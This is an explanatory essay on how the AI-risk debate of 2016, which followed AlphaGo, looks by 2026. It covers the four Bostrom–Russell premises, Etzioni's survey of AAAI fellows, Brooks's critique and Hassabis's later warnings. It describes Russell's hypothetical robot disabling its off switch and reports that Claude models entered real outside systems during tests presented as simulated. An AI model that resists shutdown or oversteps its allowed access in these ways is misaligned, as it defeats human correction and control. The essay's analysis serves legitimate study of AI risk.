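Yudkowsky describes a conference panel where leading researchers agreed that general AI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said that programs would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60%, and within months it had risen to about 70%. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, shortly after the two years had ended.

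In his reply to Hanson's side, Yudkowsky asked people to watch the assumption that the world contains many facts which humans gathered over centuries and which AI could not absorb quickly. That assumption has failed for written knowledge, a large part of which language models learn in months. It has held up better for physical skills, because robots still can't practise as easily as Go programs can. Yudkowsky did not name a result that would have moved him towards Hanson's view, but his argument implies that broad abilities would do so if they arrived slowly and needed components from many companies.

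Hanson said the best evidence about whether strong, broad systems have to be complex would be how complex such systems turned out to be. A reader who leaned towards his view said that a long run of AI systems gaining ability without becoming more complex would support Yudkowsky's view. Another reader thought the lack of a comparable success in unsupervised learning supported Hanson's. Language models have since achieved that success, and they have become far more capable while keeping much the same transformer design.

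They have also stayed simple in design, but their trained weights hold an enormous amount of learned detail, and people in the 2017 discussion already disagreed about whether such detail should count as complexity. If it does, Hanson can say that broad ability needed complexity after all, though he did not foresee that training would supply most of it instead of engineers building it by hand.

The evidence so far favours Hanson's view that no single project would outrun the rest. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup or another. Simple methods have achieved much more than he expected, but several companies have had this success at about the same time.

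## From the program's limits to the risk from general AI

Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about whether one AI project could outrun everyone else, but people can worry about general AI without believing that. Bostrom set out the wider case in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stuart Russell gave shorter versions in essays and talks over the next two years. It has four premises:

1. People can build AI whose abilities are at least as broad as their own.
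2. It may be hard to give such a system the goals that people intend.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction.
4. The harm could be very large.

Bostrom and Russell concluded that people should start working on the control of such systems well before anyone can build one.

### How the premises work

The main support for the first premise is the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is physically possible. Machines might also surpass people. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Bostrom describe an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine of roughly human ability builds a more capable one, which builds another. The remaining premises do not require an explosion, though one would leave less time to correct mistakes.

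For the second premise, Bostrom argued that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. A highly intelligent machine could pursue nothing but making paperclips. Russell argued that when a system maximises an objective that depends on only some features of the world, it will often push the other features to extreme values, because the objective does not limit them.

AlphaGo is a harmless example of a system giving up something its objective left out. Its objective was to win by any margin, so when it was ahead it often gave away points with slack-looking moves that made the win slightly safer. Anyone who wanted it to win by a large margin would have had to put the margin into the objective. In Go this loses a few points, but a system that manages a hospital's budget might give up something more important that nobody had thought to include.

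Russell has often used a coffee-fetching robot to explain the third premise. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and it otherwise always succeeds, its chance of success is 90%. Disabling the switch first would raise that to 100%, so a robot that picks the plan with the best chance of coffee will do so if it can. It needs no malice or fear of death. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) likewise describes the feared harm as a side effect, and rejects the idea that a machine might suddenly "wake up" and want to wipe people out.

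The third premise has exceptions, and Russell helped to find one. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), he and three colleagues at Berkeley considered a machine that is unsure what people want. In an example with invented numbers, its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and the machine leaves the decision to them, they allow a good plan and switch the machine off before a bad one, so the average rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does better by not disabling its off switch. A machine that is certain of its goal gains nothing by leaving the decision to its owner, and the benefit also shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. Russell took this as a reason to build machines that remain uncertain about their goals, which nobody yet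 knew how to do for a general system.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from his 2019 book published in IEEE Spectrum, Russell illustrated the size of the harm by comparing people with chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it. The comparison makes very large harm conceivable but does not show how likely it is.

### AlphaGo's limits and the premises

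The three common observations about AlphaGo have little effect on any of this.

| Premise | It can only play Go | It cannot explain itself | It needs a perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Broad AI can be built | True of one finished program, with no bearing on later ones | A system can be very skilled without giving reasons | Suggests that this method alone would not be enough; leaves other methods open |
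| 2. Intended goals are hard to give | Winning at Go is an exact goal, so the difficulty did not arise | People would find a wrong goal harder to notice | Many fields without a simulator also lack a clear score, which slightly supports the premise |
| 3. A system with wrong goals would resist | AlphaGo could not resist, since its model of the world ended at the board | People would find resistance harder to foresee | A system that cannot predict the world cannot plan to resist, but a learned model could remove this limit |
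| 4. The harm could be very large | A Go program can do almost no harm, unlike a broad system | No bearing on the amount | No bearing once a system works outside games |

The first column gives the reasons AlphaGo itself was safe. Bostrom and Russell had never suggested that it was dangerous, because their argument was about systems that nobody had built. The simulator objection comes closest to challenging their first premise. If AlphaGo's method needed a perfect simulator, general AI would have to wait for a different method. In 2016 that was a fair reason to expect a long wait, but not to conclude that no other method would be found. The three observations therefore affect, at most, when general AI might arrive and which method might produce it.

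Some critics did attack the premises directly. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Chimpanzees, for example, do better than people on some tests of short-term memory. Russell replied that by this reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either, and that this would not protect chimpanzees from humans. Daniela Rus's red button was an objection to the third premise, but neither her objection nor Kelly's had anything to do with Go.

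### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People who emphasised AlphaGo's limits could conclude modestly that the win was no sign that danger was near, or more strongly that there was no danger to prepare for. The AlphaGo team and Karpathy went no further than the modest conclusion. Etzioni mostly didn't either, although the presentation of his best-known article suggests the stronger one.

Etzioni's *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* appeared in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016. He included "even" the potential risk of superintelligence in a list of valid concerns about AI, and denied only that the available data supported predictions of superintelligence "on the foreseeable horizon". The headline makes a much stronger claim, as does the line beneath it, which says that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity.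 Littman's essay in March had a similar mismatch between the top of the page and the text.

The philosopher Don Howard of Notre Dame did draw the strong conclusion, basing it on the narrowness of AI systems. In *Apocalyptomania*, he pointed out that companies were developing separate systems for translation, medical diagnosis and Go, and wrote that "No one is trying to build an all-encompassing, universal, AI". He saw no cost advantage in a universal system and expected future AI to remain tailored to specific tasks. If he had been right, the first premise might have been true in principle but irrelevant in practice.

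Howard attributed the Go program to Microsoft, but it belonged to DeepMind, whose founders had been trying to build general AI since 2010. In a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that they had pitched investors a plan to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. Howard's economic argument was more reasonable. Specialised tools often are better and cheaper, as Littman had also argued with his example of handaxes and hoes. But a company that has paid to train one language model can sell it to programmers, lawyers and schoolchildren, so each task may cost less than it would with a separate system.

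A 2016 report from AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, concluded without relying on Go that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably not even possible. In IEEE Spectrum, Russell called it surprising that AI researchers were now claiming superhuman AI is impossible, since their field had long defended its possibility against outsiders.

### Etzioni's survey of AI researchers

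Etzioni based his article on a survey he had run. In early March 2016, around the time of the Seoul match, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent the survey, a single question, to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. It gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

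Eighty fellows replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results as percentages, from which the numbers of people follow.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two rows and reported that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He contrasted this with the expert surveys in *Superintelligence*, which gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. He objected that Bostrom had not reported the response rates or the wording of the questions, and had relied partly on members of a Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom's paper does report both. Of 549 people, 170 replied, including 26 from the Greek association. Etzioni had a higher response rate than they did (41% compared with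 31%), but fewer replies.

On 2 November, MIT Technology Review published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply by Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. The earlier poll had asked this, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered it gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad on balance or extremely bad. Some caution is also warranted about that figure, because only 29 of the 100 researchers replied and "bad on balance" includes outcomes far short of catastrophe.

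Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed. Someone who gave superintelligence a 30% chance within 25 years would still have ticked "more than 25 years", because respondents had to give a date, not a probability. Russell had ticked that box. Bostrom thought that respondents to the surveys in his own book assigned too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

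They argued mainly that general AI could pose a risk even if it was far off. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom had said explicitly that his argument did not assume "that we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence". They also cited Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

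Etzioni could fairly object to the climate comparison. By 2016, scientists had been measuring global warming for decades, while the case that superintelligence was dangerous rested on arguments about machines that did not exist. In his response, printed below theirs, he insisted that scientists should assess such risks from data. But nobody can collect data on a machine before building it, and a rule that only data count would delay preparation until it was too late. A survey of when experts expect superintelligence does not provide the missing data, because it does not cover what would happen after superintelligence arrived.

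In the response, Etzioni also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Between the article and the response, he had made the survey sound more decisive than it was. He told Scientific American in October that he had asked the fellows about a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense". The actual question was about a much higher level of intelligence, so the answers were a poor guide to when the fellows expected human-level AI.

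### Brooks on performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and was one of the 80 respondents, had a more general explanation for why people overestimate AI. When a person does something well, observers can guess what else that person can do. They make the same guess about a machine, and are usually wrong. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives the example of a program that labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that also knows where the baby is, roughly how a baby is put together and how to pick one up. The program of the time lacked this knowledge and could have labelled a collage of body parts as a baby.

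Brooks discussed the error in a longer essay of October 2017, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He added that people who imagine a sudden superintelligence forget that the rest of the world will change too. Less capable machines will come first, he argued, and people will learn from living with them.

His warning was sound, and it applied to AlphaGo. But Bostrom and Russell begin by assuming that broad competence exists and ask what would follow; they do not infer it from one performance. Someone can therefore agree with everything Brooks wrote about the baby photograph and still accept all four premises.

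Brooks went further, writing that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". He compared them to seeing better petrol engines and concluding that warp drives were around the corner. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because people already have general intelligence, while nobody has ever seen a warp drive. His own account of deep learning also counts against his confidence. It took thirty years to get from backpropagation, the basic method for training neural networks, to deep learning, and during that time many researchers were sure that the method had no future. Brooks wrote of the next steps that "we really have no idea how hard it will be", which is inconsistent with being sure that they are far off.

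### The case for leaving the problem until later

The sceptics had a better argument for putting the problem off, one that holds even if general AI is possible and dangerous. Researchers and governments have limited attention, and in 2016 AI was already affecting jobs, weapons and loan decisions, with identifiable victims. Etzioni wanted people to work on these problems first. He also proposed "AI guardians", programs that would check, for example, that a bank's loan software obeyed the law. This was a modest version of the oversight that people worried about general AI were asking for.

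Nobody knew what general AI would look like, so safety research on imaginary machines could easily turn out to be about the wrong ones. In a talk, Etzioni repeated Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which implies that the first settlers would be much better placed to solve the problem than anyone on Earth. Brooks's point about gradual change supports this.

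Overclaiming also does harm. Etzioni complained of headlines such as Newsweek's "Artificial Intelligence Is Coming, and It Could Wipe Us Out". AI research had twice lost much of its funding, in the 1970s and the late 1980s, after researchers made promises they could not keep. If researchers predicted disaster and it did not happen, the public might ignore a later, better-founded warning.

Many specialists held something like this view. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers showed some of them Russell's version of the risk argument (the questions are in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*). About 70% of those respondents said the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

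Whether that was sensible depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how distant the danger is. If general AI is forty years away, people can wait ten years to start safety work that takes thirty, but they have to start at once if it takes forty. The World Economic Forum's 2014 article called for early research because its two writers thought that making human-level AI safe would probably take several decades, even though they expected it to arrive later than most AI scientists did.

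The point about unfamiliar machines turned out to be half right. Much of the early theory concerned agents with an explicit goal written into them, which language models don't have. Language models learned a great deal from human writing about what people want, which makes the crudest versions of the paperclip story less plausible. Other early safety work applied well to language models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were worried about badly specified goals chose a toy problem, training a simulated robot to do a backflip. They asked people which of two short clips looked better, and needed about 900 such comparisons. Years later, developers used the same technique to turn language models into useful assistants.

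Russell replied to the Mars comparison that people were already building the rocket. He wrote that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

### How far away it was

None of the fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived by March 2026. The six who chose 10 to 25 years expected it between 2026 and 2041, and the rest expected it later or not at all.

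The evidence Etzioni gave for the distance did not last nearly as long. He had written that AI had "achieved superintelligence in board games" yet could not score above 60% on an eighth-grade science test. In 2019, Aristo, a program from his institute, scored over 90% on the diagram-free multiple-choice questions in New York's eighth-grade science exam. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, was one of the 44 fellows who signed their answers. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

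In 2020 Etzioni named the "canaries" he would treat as early signs that human-level AI was approaching. *new article from oren etzioni*, a forum post about his essay, lists them: machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. He expected ample time after the first canary fell to design reliable off-switches. By his test, at least some of the canaries have now fallen. Language models could already solve most of the original Winograd schemas by 2020. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though not everywhere or in all weather, and language-model agents can set up and run machine-learning experiments. AI systems help doctors but do not yet replace them.

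The post adds, in Etzioni's favour, that engineers would have to solve smaller versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors could go into general use. It leaves open whether those solutions would also work for a much more capable system.

Opinion is still divided. In the Stanford interview that McDowell published, Hassabis expected general AI in 2030, give or take a year. He also said that the economists he talks to are fairly sceptical and ask where the effect on GDP is. It is reasonable to ask that about what AI has done so far, but the answer is weak evidence about when general AI will arrive. If Hassabis is even roughly right, Etzioni's "decades away if not centuries away" was too reassuring, because there would not have been several decades to prepare.

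### Hassabis in 2026

Hassabis had agreed with much of what the sceptics said about AlphaGo, but he still worried about general AI. According to Mugglehead's *Google DeepMind CEO warns of peril should we lose control of AI*, he told the India AI Impact Summit that two dangers needed immediate attention: people would turn useful systems to harmful ends, and autonomous systems would do things nobody intended as they became more capable and independent. He repeated both concerns in August, in a video about AI "going rogue" that ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presents.

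He had explained the second in more detail a year earlier, in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He said people would have to understand what such systems were doing and surround them with guardrails that a highly capable, self-improving system could not move. He called this "an extremely difficult challenge". This view, from the person who led the development of AlphaGo, is close to the third premise.

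At Stanford he also explained why laboratories might not take enough care. He said they were in a prisoners' dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A laboratory that spends another six months on safety tests loses ground to one that does not. According to McDowell's transcript, he said he would have preferred to build general AI slowly, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived ten years later. Instead, progress was "running ahead of the understanding of it". Competition makes the preparation Bostrom and Russell wanted less likely to happen in time, although it is not one of their four premises.

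TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reports that in July Hassabis published an essay that said general AI was "only a few short years away" and called for urgent action. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes Hassabis's proposal for an American-led standards body, modelled on the organisation through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. The new body would vet the most capable models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary.

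A sceptic can discount some of this. The head of an AI company benefits when people believe its products will soon be immensely powerful, and established companies often cope with regulation better than new ones. Hassabis himself complained that some of his peers spoke with far too much certainty and might have other motives, such as raising money. His date for general AI is a judgement, like everyone else's. Still, self-interest does not explain why he would have chosen a slower route, and his description of the control problem matches the one Russell gave before there was a market for it.

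In September, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests the models had been told were simulated.

In Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis called the year's AI hacking incidents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar "incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026) reports his warning that serious incidents could follow within one or two years unless companies and governments strengthened security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same conference that AI systems should have built-in "safety brakes", especially where they control critical infrastructure. Ten years earlier, Rus had assumed that there would always be a red button.

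A model that enters a real system during a supposedly simulated test is doing something its developers did not intend. This is relevant mainly to the second premise, since the third concerns resisting correction, which is different. Hassabis thought today's systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but the same weaknesses will have bigger consequences as the systems get stronger.
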